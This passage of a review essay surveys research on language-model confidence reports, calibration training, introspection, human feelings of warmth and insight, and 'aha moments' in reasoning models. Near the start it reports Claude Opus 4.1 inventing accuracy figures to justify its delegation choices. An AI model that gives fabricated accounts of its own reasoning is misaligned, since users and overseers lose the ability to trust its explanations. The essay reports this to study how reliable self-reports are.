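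The models' decisions about when to delegate rarely helped the team. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above that of the better player alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Models often relied on misleading clues. For example, several delegated factual questions more often when the answers were numerical, although they did better than average on those. OpenAI's models also seldom delegated, which would hide any information they had about their own weak points.

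When Ackerman asked the models how confident they were, their reports generally depended more on surface clues and less on entropy than their decisions in the game did. The models acted on information that their reports reflected less well, which is behavioral evidence that some information is lost when models express their confidence.

Models' explanations for their decisions were even less reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 justified delegating one question by claiming it had answered 22% of the earlier questions correctly, and justified answering another by claiming 64%. It had no record of its score and had made up both figures.

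### Confidence as readiness to submit

Opus 4.1 seemed to fit its figures to its decisions. Stated confidence in general may be similarly connected to what a model is about to do. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* by collecting the confidence and the decision separately. A model first answers a question, then rates its confidence in a separate step. The prompts don't mention the later decision. Later the model sees the question and its answer again, along with any reasoning trace, and chooses whether to submit the answer to a fictitious user or say "I don't know".

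For every model and question set, Kumaran calculates how well the confidence predicts the decision and how well it predicts whether the answer is right, then takes the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Four reasoning models were tested on four benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would submit its answer than of whether the answer was right. The median difference was 0.16. For four models without reasoning, it was 0.13 over eight combinations.

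This result alone doesn't show that the confidence contains anything other than an honest estimate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 60% on half its answers and 80% on the other half, and submits only the answers at 80%. Its confidence predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62, because many answers at 60% are right and some at 80% are wrong. We should expect a positive difference between the two AUROCs from any model that acts on its confidence.

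To separate the two explanations, Kumaran used the probability that the models without reasoning computed for the option they chose. These probabilities predicted correctness better than the stated confidence did, and the difference $\Delta$ for them was close to zero. Kumaran then removed from the stated confidence the part that a linear fit to these probabilities explained. If the stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted nothing. It still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64), but not correctness (median AUROC 0.49, slightly worse than chance).

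The same argument is weaker for reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long trace rather than concentrated in the choice of a final letter. In four of the seven cases where both measures were available, their stated confidence predicted correctness better than the computed probability did. The part of stated confidence that the computed probability doesn't explain could therefore include information about correctness. There is strong evidence that these models' confidence follows the decision, but not that it does so for reasons unrelated to correctness.

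Kumaran also trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B at the position just after the answer, before the model had seen the choice between submitting and abstaining. One predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.66. Some gap is expected because the decision depends on the model and the prompt, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. The probes show that something close to a decision was already present when the model would have reported its confidence.

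Every model abstained more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right. High stated confidence is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than its close connection to the model's behavior might suggest.

### What training rewards

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that this reward does not depend on the model's confidence. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence gets the same reward as one given with 10%, so nothing in the training discourages the model from being confident when it is wrong.

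A calibration term changes this. In a method called RLCR, the model states a confidence $q$ after its answer and receives

$$r = a - (q-a)^2$$

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use the same reward in a different form: $2q-q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

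As with the Brier score, the penalty $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when the stated confidence $q$ equals the chance of being right $p$. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average if it states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%. The other term, $p^2$, grows with the chance of being right, so the model still scores higher by solving more problems.

The term $a$ for correctness is necessary. If the reward were only $-(q-a)^2$, a model with a 50% chance of success that stated 50% confidence would receive −0.25 on average. It could receive the maximum of 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

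In Guo and colleagues' experiment, this training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model's internal representations changed little, and the researchers take this as a sign that training sharpened a signal that was already there.

They also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning, which is closer to a report on work in progress. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Under these rewards, the marker pays off when

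$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%$$

Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a warning marker rose from 38% to 59%. The first marker could appear anywhere in the response.

A forecast made before the work and a confidence stated after it should aim at different targets, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER*. Before the model starts, the right number is its success rate on the problem. Afterwards, it is the chance that this particular answer is correct. Their method asks for both numbers in the same response. The model attempts each training problem several times, and attempt $i$ earns

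$$R_i = a_i + f_i + \bigl[1-(q_i^{\text{before}}-\bar{a})^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(q_i^{\text{after}}-a_i)^2\bigr]$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the share of successful attempts at the problem and $f_i$ is 1 if the response has the right format.

The researchers trained a small and a larger model on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested them on similar problems and on three unfamiliar sets. The table gives the ECE, then the AUROC, of the confidence that the larger model (30 billion parameters) stated after answering. It covers the mathematics problems and two of the unfamiliar sets, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions).

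| Training of the 30B model | Mathematics | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response format only | 0.137, 0.61 | 0.248, 0.63 | 0.887, 0.58 |
| Correct answers only | 0.162, 0.53 | 0.400, 0.50 | 0.942, 0.51 |
| RLCR | 0.029, 0.81 | 0.130, 0.62 | 0.437, 0.67 |
| CALIBER | 0.022, 0.80 | 0.025, 0.73 | 0.399, 0.67 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the reports worse on all three sets, and almost eliminated the difference between reports on right answers and reports on wrong ones. Both calibration methods reversed this, and CALIBER did so with little loss of accuracy (81.7% on the mathematics problems, compared with 83.3% when training rewarded only correct answers). The GPQA result is the most encouraging for hard problems, because the model got only 58% of the questions right and had not trained on science questions. On SimpleQA, where the model got 5% right, its confidence was still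 far too high.

A model can also have a low ECE after training even though its confidence barely distinguishes the problems it gets right from those it gets wrong. Another method in the comparison, which elicited confidence only before the answer, had an ECE of 0.023 on the mathematics problems but an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The model had learned to report little more than its average success rate.

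Comparing the two numbers in CALIBER also shows how much the model's work changes its estimate. On the unfamiliar sets, the smaller model's confidence moved slightly in the right direction between the forecast and the final report, rising by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and falling by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

Even after calibration training, a model's written confidence score loses some of the available information. Before a model writes "0.8", it computes a probability for every digit that could come next. Fan and colleagues replaced the written number with the probability-weighted average of these digits. Changing only how the output was read in this way raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.64 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B without further training.

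Their own method, CREDO, drops the written number altogether. The model ends its response with one of two reserved tokens, for high and low confidence, and the relative probability of the two serves as the confidence. This value can vary smoothly, and training can adjust it directly instead of rewarding whichever number the model happened to write. In one training run on mathematics, CREDO compared with the other methods as follows:

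| Training of Qwen3-8B | Share correct | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.82 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.84 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.93 |

A user who reads only the text learns only whether confidence is "high" or "low", because the more informative number requires access to the model's output probabilities. These results concern finished answers, not the whole-run forecasts that Hathidara trained.

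### Whether a report is introspection

A model can report accurately on its work by reading what it has written, and researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection. According to *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan count as introspection any accurate description of an internal state that the state itself helped cause. Their example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. A model wrote a sentence about elephants and correctly judged from it whether its temperature was high or low.

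Song and colleagues object that this definition is too broad. A patient who reads a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever has correctly reported an internal state, but not by introspection. Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that the model's process must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

On the temperature task, four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when it asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same prompt and sentence, and they did no better than chance at either.

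Temperature is a poor stand-in for confidence because it is applied after a model has computed its probabilities, so there is little reason for the model to represent it. The delegation game is closer to the reports people rely on, and its results suggest that models use some information about their own uncertainty. But Ackerman's controls don't include how uncertain other models were about each question. If all models struggle with the same questions, another model of similar ability might predict the decisions just as well. Song and colleagues themselves cite work by Binder and others that found privileged access in larger models after special training.

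An odd consequence of the stricter definition is that the same report might count as introspection for a user who sees only the text but not for a company with access to the hidden states. The company could run a probe on those states using less computation than the model needs to write a percentage.

For someone deciding whether to trust a model's report on a hard problem, how the report compares with an outside reader's judgment matters more than what it is called. A user who doesn't have time to read a long trace can benefit from an accurate summary, whether or not the model has privileged access to its own internal states. If the user already has the trace, "almost there" is useful only if it predicts success better than an equally capable model could from the same text.

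## How people judge closeness on routine and insight problems

In the 1980s, psychologists compared people's reports about their own problem solving with what an outsider could predict. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) asked people which problems they expected to solve and, while they worked, how close they felt to a solution. The researchers wanted to know whether these judgments differ between routine problems, which people solve by known steps, and insight problems, which require a new way of seeing the problem.

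Earlier work gave a reason to expect people to judge closeness differently on routine and insight problems. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had proposed that people solve many problems by comparing the current state with the goal and choosing moves that reduce the gap. Someone who works this way can measure the remaining distance and should feel steadily closer. They can't do this if the solution depends on an idea that hasn't occurred to them yet.

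### Predictions before the attempt

The larger of the two experiments tested students at the University of British Columbia. The routine problems came from a high school algebra textbook and included tasks such as factoring $x^2+6x+9$. The insight problems were short puzzles. In one, water lilies double in area every 24 hours and cover a lake after 60 days, and the student has to say on which day they cover half of it. (The answer is day 59, which is obvious once one works backward from the end.)

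The experimenter set aside any problem that a student could answer immediately. When five of one kind remained, the student ranked them from most to least likely, in their judgment, to be solved in four minutes. Psychologists call this a feeling-of-knowing judgment. The student also estimated the probability of solving each problem, then attempted all five.

The researchers scored each ranking with a statistic called gamma, which, like AUROC, compares every pair of a solved and an unsolved problem. If the student ranked the solved problem higher in $C$ pairs and lower in $D$ pairs, then

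$$\gamma = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Gamma is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. When there are no ties, it equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so a gamma of 0.40 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70. Students needed at least one success and one failure on each kind of problem to be scored, which left 48 of the 73.

| | Algebra problems | Insight problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share solved | 73% | 59% |
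| Actual share solved | 55% | 34% |
| Gamma of the student's own ranking | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Gamma of a ranking by how many students solved each problem | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The students had some idea which algebra problems they would solve, but their rankings of the insight problems were not significantly better than chance. Metcalfe had found the same weakness in *Feeling of Knowing in Memory and Problem Solving* (1986), where people could predict fairly well which forgotten trivia answers they would later remember, but not which insight problems they would solve.

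The last row of the table shows that some insight problems were reliably harder than others, so there were differences to predict. Ranking the problems by the group's success rate predicted an individual's results very well. An experimenter who knew only how the group had done could therefore predict a student's successes better than the student could, even on algebra. The group ranking had a slight unfair advantage because it included the student's own results, but these made up only about 2% of it.

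Students were overconfident by 18 percentage points on algebra problems and 25 on insight problems. The evidence that overconfidence was greater on insight problems is weak. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and Metcalfe and Wiebe note that it could disappear on a different scale of measurement.

### Warmth during the attempt

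While working, the students gave a warmth rating every 15 seconds by marking a three-centimeter line that ran from cold to hot. For each problem a student solved, the researchers measured how far the mark had moved between the first rating and the last one before the answer. They left out the rating given with the answer, because by then the student had the solution.

Over the last minute before a correct answer, warmth rose gradually on algebra problems and hardly at all on insight problems. The usual gamma for this difference is 0.32, or 0.35 when the rise is measured relative to the time taken. When the same student solved an algebra problem and an insight problem, warmth rose more on the algebra problem about two times in three, so the difference is clear on average but many individual problems don't follow it.

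The smaller experiment used puzzles with several steps instead of algebra. In one, the solver had to measure out 77 ounces of water using containers of 163, 14, 25 and 11 ounces. One solution is to fill the largest container, then pour off 25 ounces three times and 11 ounces once, which leaves 138, 113, 88 and then 77 ounces. The solver can see that each step brings the amount closer to 77.

Warmth ratings again rose more on these puzzles than on insight problems, but with only 19 usable participants the evidence is weak. Metcalfe and Wiebe count both of their measures as significant, with $t$ values of 2.02 and 1.63. By standard tables, the first is significant only on a one-tailed test, and the second is just short of significance even then. The evidence for a difference in warmth therefore comes mainly from the algebra experiment, in which the two kinds of problem also differed in other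 ways, such as how familiar they were from school.

### When rising warmth is a bad sign

Metcalfe's *Premonitions of Insight Predict Impending Error* (1986) compared how close people felt to a solution before right and wrong answers. According to *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, people wrote down a warmth rating from 0 (cold) to 10 (certain of having the solution) every 10 seconds, or every 15 in a second experiment. According to Metcalfe and Wiebe's summary, warmth rose by no more than one point over the whole attempt in 78% of the correctly solved problems and anagrams. Before wrong answers, it tended to rise gradually, so on these problems a growing sense of closeness suggested that the answer would be wrong.

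Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016) offer an explanation in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*. Participants in the early experiments had to be fully confident before they gave an answer, so those with a doubtful idea had to persuade themselves that it was good enough before offering it. Their warmth would rise as they did so, whereas participants who found the right idea didn't need to persuade themselves.

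If this explanation is right, whether rising warmth warns of an error depends on the type of problem. On algebra, warmth also rises before correct answers, because the solver is completing steps that lead to the answer. An observer who sees only the rising ratings can't tell whether the solver is getting closer to the solution or getting used to a mistake.

### The same problem with and without insight

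Comparing puzzles with algebra doesn't show whether the difference in warmth comes from insight or from something else about the problems. Hedne and colleagues avoided this by using problems that people can solve with or without insight. They showed 51 students 32 short videos of magic tricks and asked how each trick worked. In one trick, a ball vanishes and then reappears under a cup. A student might suddenly realize that there are two balls, or first notice that the magician never put the ball in his hand and then work out the rest.

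Each video lasted 15 seconds and played up to three times, and students rated their warmth between plays. They stopped the video when they had a solution, reported whether it had come with an Aha experience, wrote it down and rated their confidence. The researchers told them that an Aha solution appears "out of nowhere", but didn't mention confidence. After excluding some attempts, including those without an answer, the researchers analyzed 971 solutions, of which 29% came with an Aha.

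Warmth ratings rose by an average of 2.9 points on a 100-point scale before Aha solutions and 0.3 points before the others, but the difference was not significant. Only 212 solutions had enough ratings for this comparison, and each of those had just three or four.

This result replicates half of the finding from the 1987 algebra experiment. Warmth again stayed nearly flat before insight solutions, but it didn't rise gradually before other solutions. There was less reason to expect such a rise here than on algebra, because a person who works out a magic trick without an Aha may still have no sequence of known steps by which to judge the remaining distance.

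Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018) did find a difference with word puzzles. In *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, 36 people saw three words at a time, such as "power", "shoe" and "radish", and tried to find a fourth that forms a compound with each ("horse"). They rated their warmth from 0 to 4 about every five seconds. Over the last three ratings before a correct solution, warmth rose by 2.6 points when the solution came with an Aha and by 1.4 points when it didn't.

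Some of this rise may have come after people had found the solution. Kizilirmak and colleagues kept the last rating, which Hedne and colleagues usually left out because a person might already have the answer by then. Kizilirmak and colleagues had also told participants that an Aha solution comes suddenly, so people may have used the label for solutions that followed a jump in their own ratings.

Feeling cold on a word puzzle is weak evidence that a person won't solve it. On unsolved puzzles, average warmth stayed between 0 and 1 for the full 30 seconds. But it was also low shortly before an Aha solution. Two ratings before the end, it averaged at most about 1.4, since it then rose by 2.6 points on a scale that stops at 4. Someone who gave up whenever they felt cold would abandon many attempts that were seconds away from success.

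### The feeling that arrives with the solution

People judge warmth before they have a solution, whereas the Aha feeling comes with a possible solution that they can check against the problem. In the lily puzzle, a student may have no sense of progress until they think to count backward. They can then confirm at once that a lake half covered on day 59 will be fully covered on day 60. The feeling can therefore be informative even though nothing beforehand signaled that it was coming.

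Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen, in *The Eureka Heuristic*, cite several studies in which solutions that came with a feeling of insight were more often correct. In one, people squeezed a device that measured grip strength as soon as they felt an insight, before they could reflect on the answer. On problems that depend on unconscious processing, solutions that came with this feeling were substantially more likely to be correct, and accuracy was higher when the feeling was more intense.

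Hedne and colleagues found the same relationship with magic tricks. Students were right 57% of the time when they reported an Aha and 37% of the time when they didn't, so an Aha was useful but fallible evidence that a solution was correct.

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that the feeling of insight reflects how well a new idea fits with what the person already knows. If so, it should be more reliable in experts than in people with little or mistaken knowledge of a subject. They call concluding that an idea is true only because it came with this feeling the "insight fallacy". The mathematician Yitang Zhang felt sure at once that his idea about twin primes would work, and he was right, but he still needed several months to verify it.

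Ormerod and Ross, in *Modelling insight as a creative domain*, doubt that an Aha feeling generally indicates a correct solution. People who run out of time or guess rarely report an Aha, so most of these failures lower the measured accuracy of solutions without insight. Many laboratory puzzles also make a correct answer easy to recognize. They report that on more complex problems with no clearly correct answer, the feeling follows the person's confidence whether or not the solution is right.

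The first of these points only partly applies to the magic tricks, because Hedne and colleagues excluded attempts without an answer. Wrong guesses could still have lowered the accuracy of solutions without an Aha. The point about recognizable answers matters more for research problems, where checking an idea can take far longer than coming up with it.

People also held on to wrong solutions more firmly when they had felt an Aha. After writing down a solution, the students in the magic study chose from four possible explanations of the trick. When their own solution had been wrong, they reported choosing the option most like it in 63% of cases with an Aha and 51% of cases without one.

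Hedne and colleagues also conclude that confidence reflected accuracy more closely for solutions without insight, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.64 for solutions without insight, which was clearly above chance, and 0.57 for Aha solutions, which was not significantly above chance. The direct comparison between the two, based on 33 students, was not significant. When the researchers pooled all the solutions, average confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones by 7 points with an Aha and 8.5 points without.

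### Whether insight is defined by its own feeling

Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining insight by warmth. A problem counts as an insight problem for someone if their warmth stays flat and then jumps at the solution. The same puzzle can therefore be an insight problem for a beginner and a routine problem for an expert. But this definition also makes the claim that warmth stays flat before insight true by definition, so no experiment could disprove it.

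Ormerod and Ross raise the same objection to studies that rely on the Aha feeling. Researchers treat the feeling both as a sign that a person used a special process and as evidence that the process exists. Even an accurate description of the experience may not reveal how the person reached the solution.

The usual reply is that researchers can classify problems before anyone reports a feeling. Metcalfe and Wiebe did this by relying mainly on earlier authors' classifications. But their selection wasn't fully independent of participants' reports, because they felt free to drop puzzles that participants in earlier studies had described as ones where you "grind out" the solution. They also admitted that their criterion for an insight problem was not well defined.

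It would be better to classify problems by how they mislead people. The nine-dot problem asks for four straight lines that pass through every dot in a three-by-three square, without lifting the pen. Only about 5% of people solve it within ten minutes. In a model described by Ormerod and Ross, people judge their progress by how many dots remain for each line they have left. Someone who draws along the top, right and bottom of the square has crossed off seven dots with three lines. This looks like good progress, but no fourth line from there can reach both remaining dots. The solution requires lines that extend beyond the square, and people rarely try them while moves inside the square still seem to work.

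On some problems, people can have a definite sense of progress that is wrong, because they are measuring progress by something that doesn't lead to the solution. This misleading measure gives researchers a reason to call the problem an insight problem without asking people how the solution felt.

If researchers classify problems without relying on the feeling of insight, they can test whether problem type and feeling go together. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016) did this in *Insight Is Not in the Problem* by collecting Aha ratings across problem types they had defined in advance. In a later study by Webb and others that Ormerod and Ross cite, anagrams produced the strongest feelings of insight, and classic insight problems produced weaker ones than classic non-insight problems. A finding about insight problems therefore may not hold for solutions that feel like insights. The algebra experiment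 concerned insight problems, while the magic study concerned solutions that feel like insights, which is another reason their results can differ without contradicting each other.

### Whether thinking aloud gets in the way

Asking people to report on their work could also change how well they do it. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had concluded from a large review that thinking aloud generally doesn't hurt performance if people simply say what comes to mind. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) tested whether this holds for insight problems.

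In the first experiment, students stopped after two minutes on each puzzle and spent 90 seconds either writing down how they had been trying to solve it or doing a crossword. Those who wrote solved 35.6% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% for those who did the crossword. The second experiment added a group that worked without interruption and solved 51.2%, compared with 47.5% after a crossword and 37.3% after writing. Since the crossword group did no better than the uninterrupted group, the gap arose because writing about their strategies made people worse at the puzzles, not because the crossword gave them a helpful break.

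Some of the harm may have come from expecting to write. In the first experiment, students in the writing group knew they would have to describe their strategies and may have started putting them into words. They solved 15.3% of the puzzles in the two minutes before each interruption, compared with 21.7% in the crossword group, although this difference was not significant by itself.

The other two experiments used ordinary thinking aloud. In the third, thinking aloud reduced success on insight problems but not on routine ones of similar difficulty. In the fourth, success again fell on insight problems, by 35 percentage points, compared with less than 2 on routine problems. Each of these figures comes from only three problems. Schooler and colleagues had also picked the insight problems that showed the strongest effect of writing in the first two experiments, so the effect may be smaller on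 the average insight problem.

Schooler and colleagues also tested whether people who think aloud feel obliged to stick with an approach they have already described. Some participants received a hint that they might be stuck in one way of thinking and should consider another. With this hint, thinking aloud still lowered success on insight problems, by 22 points, and now also lowered success on routine problems, by 29 points. The researchers suggest that the hint led people to search their memory for hidden tricks even on routine problems, and that talking interfered with this search.

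The procedure may have contributed to the harm. Schooler and colleagues followed the standard method for thinking aloud and prompted anyone who stayed silent for more than 15 seconds to keep talking. An earlier study by Helen Durkin had found that people often fall silent just before a sudden solution.

Even a detailed account of someone's work may not show how close they are to a solution. In the second experiment, a few students describing what they had tried on a pyramid puzzle wrote down the correct solution without realizing it was correct. People can also be stuck without noticing or mentioning it. *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* cites growing evidence that people report fewer impasses than their behavior indicates.

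## Insight problems and sudden changes of course in language models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers gave R1-Zero no worked examples to imitate. They had it attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforced the attempts that ended in a correct answer in the required format.

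Partway through this training, the model tried to find the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x \quad (a>1)$$

The model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation. Later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

The restart contains no new idea, at least in the published excerpt, which ends with the model about to square both sides a second time, as it had before. The model could have changed its approach by setting $y=\sqrt{a+x}$, which gives $x^2=a-y$ and $y^2=a+x$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $y^2-x^2=x+y$, and dividing by $x+y$, which is positive, leaves $y-x=1$. The fourth-degree equation then reduces to the quadratic $x^2+x+1-a=0$, whose only positive solution is $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$.

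The researchers also used "aha moment" for the point in training when the model suddenly began to write "wait" more often as it reflected on its work. Over the whole of training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents the behavior as evidence of the model's growing reasoning ability. But the model's use of "wait" and its accuracy could both have increased during training without one causing the other.

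Models may also pick up the habit of reconsidering before this kind of training, during pre-training, when they learn from general text. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers gave models flawed reasoning followed by the word "Wait". The models commented explicitly on the error more often as pre-training went on.

Counting words like "wait" can't show whether a model has changed its approach. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched R1's output for expressions such as "recheck" and "try again", and "wait" made up about 97% of the matches. A model can write "wait" before it tries a new method, corrects a sign or repeats what it has just done. To find out whether anything improves after the word, researchers have to check whether the method changed and compare the outcomes.

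### An insight defined by its results

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, made this comparison on more than a million reasoning traces. They trained small models by a method like DeepSeek's and saved a copy, called a checkpoint, every 50 training steps. Let $S=1$ if a trace contains a change of approach, which they call a shift. A problem $q$ produces an "Aha!" moment at checkpoint $k$ if every earlier checkpoint $i$ satisfies

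$$P_i(\text{correct}\mid q) < \delta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad P_i(S=1\mid q) < \delta_2$$

and checkpoint $k$ itself satisfies

$$P_k(\text{correct}\mid q,\,S=1) - P_k(\text{correct}\mid q) > \delta_3$$

The three conditions are that the model previously failed the problem, that it previously changed course on it only rarely, and that its attempts with a change of course now succeed more often than its attempts overall. The thresholds $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ set how strict each condition is.

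One event that met the definition came from a problem that involved minimizing $1/a+1/b+4/c+16/d$ for positive numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that add up to 1. In one of eight attempts, the model's first approach gave no finite minimum, so it switched to a standard inequality between averages and found the correct answer, 64. The other seven attempts contained no shift and failed, so the measured gain was 87.5 percentage points.

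This looks much more like an insight than DeepSeek's example, but the gain is based on a single trace. If one of eight attempts contains a shift and one succeeds, there is a one-in-eight chance that they are the same attempt even if shifts have no effect on success.

The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which attempted each problem eight times at 20 checkpoints and four temperatures. The problems were 500 mathematics problems, 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides blocked cars out of the way, and 130 cryptic crossword clues. The clues come closest to insight problems because the obvious reading misleads the solver. The answer to "Shoe liner at home on fish", for example, is INSOLE, formed from IN ("at home") and SOLE ("fish"), and is unrelated to fishing. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, attempted only the mathematics problems.

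To detect shifts, the researchers first searched each trace for expressions such as "wait" or "I was wrong". GPT-4o then judged whether the model had actually changed its plan. Switching methods for solving an equation counted, but fixing an arithmetic slip did not. On 20 test traces, GPT-4o matched the human volunteers' majority judgment 90% of the time. Any two volunteers agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so even people find it hard to judge what counts as a change of approach.

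### Rare shifts and lower accuracy

About 6% of all traces contained a shift. The table also includes GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers tested without further training.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
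| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

(The figures for R1 conflict. Another passage of the study puts its shift rate on mathematics at 0.25% or less.)

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report an overall accuracy of 2.57% in traces with a shift and 16.44% in traces without one. This comparison makes shifts look worse than they are, because about 83% of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. Even if shifts had made no difference within any task, this mix of tasks would have lowered the accuracy of traces with a shift to about 5%.

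The separate results for mathematics are better evidence. For the smallest model, the estimated chance that an answer was right fell from 32% to 14% when there was a shift in approach, so a user could reasonably treat a shift as a warning sign. But shifts were so rare that a user could learn almost nothing from their absence, and most wrong answers came without one.

On crosswords, the smallest model was right more often when it changed course. The advantage came from low temperatures, where the model almost always chooses the most probable next token. At temperature zero, it was right 37% of the time when it changed course and 8% of the time when it didn't. But its eight attempts at each clue are nearly identical at that temperature, so the roughly 200 traces with a change of course may come from only a few clues. When the researchers compared attempts at the same clue across all temperatures,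 the advantage shrank to 3 percentage points and was not statistically significant. The prompt also told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so not all of these changes were spontaneous.

Events that met the full definition were even rarer. On mathematics, they were most common at the highest temperature, where 92 of 16,000 combinations of problem and checkpoint qualified under the best-performing thresholds. Their average gain was 1.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. They were rare partly because the definition excludes any problem the model had already begun to solve or on which it had often changed course. A model that regularly had useful insights throughout training would therefore produce few qualifying events.

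The study is also a weak test of what happened at DeepSeek. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B trained for 1,000 steps with a limit of 750 tokens on mathematics, and its accuracy rose only from 31% to 35%. A limit of 750 tokens left little room to fail, notice the failure and finish by another route. The limit may also explain why R1, which normally writes long traces, did worse on these problems than GPT-4o, a chat model.

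### Whether changing course does harm

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call shifts "generally harmful to accuracy". An obvious reply is that models change course when the work is going badly, so lower accuracy need not mean that the change made things worse. *Understanding Aha Moments* supports this reply. It found that humanlike expressions of this kind became more frequent as problems got harder, and that they were closely tied to expressions of uncertainty.

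The study addresses part of the reply by comparing attempts at the same problem. On mathematics, this reduced the accuracy gap from 18.4 points to 8.3 for the smallest model, from 37.9 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama 3.1-8B. Differences between problems account for more than half of the gap in all three models, but a significant gap remains in each.

That remaining gap still doesn't show that changing course does harm, because some attempts at a problem run into trouble and others don't. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times. In 80 attempts it meets no obstacle, and 60 of those succeed. In the other 20 it runs into a contradiction and changes course, and 6 succeed. Only 2 of those 20 would have succeeded if it had carried on. Accuracy is 30% when the model changes course and 75% when it doesn't, even though changing course tripled the chance of success in those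 20 attempts.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by cutting each trace just before the shift and sampling two sets of continuations, one free to change course and one prevented from doing so. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a simple intervention that blocks words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" while the model writes. The paper presents this as a way to shorten reasoning while keeping performance acceptable, which suggests that many of these words contribute little to performance. But a model can change its method without using any of them, so a test of shifts would also have to check whether the method changed in each continuation.

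*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that reasoning traces with less reviewing of earlier steps were more often correct, and that removing failed branches from traces improved performance. This suggests that failed attempts cause some of the errors by staying in the text, because the model continues to build on everything it has written. A change of course usually follows a failed attempt, so it would be associated with lower accuracy even if the change itself helped.

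In the experiment with flawed reasoning, adding "Wait" raised accuracy, and the improvement depended on whether the model then explicitly identified a problem. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* expresses the result as

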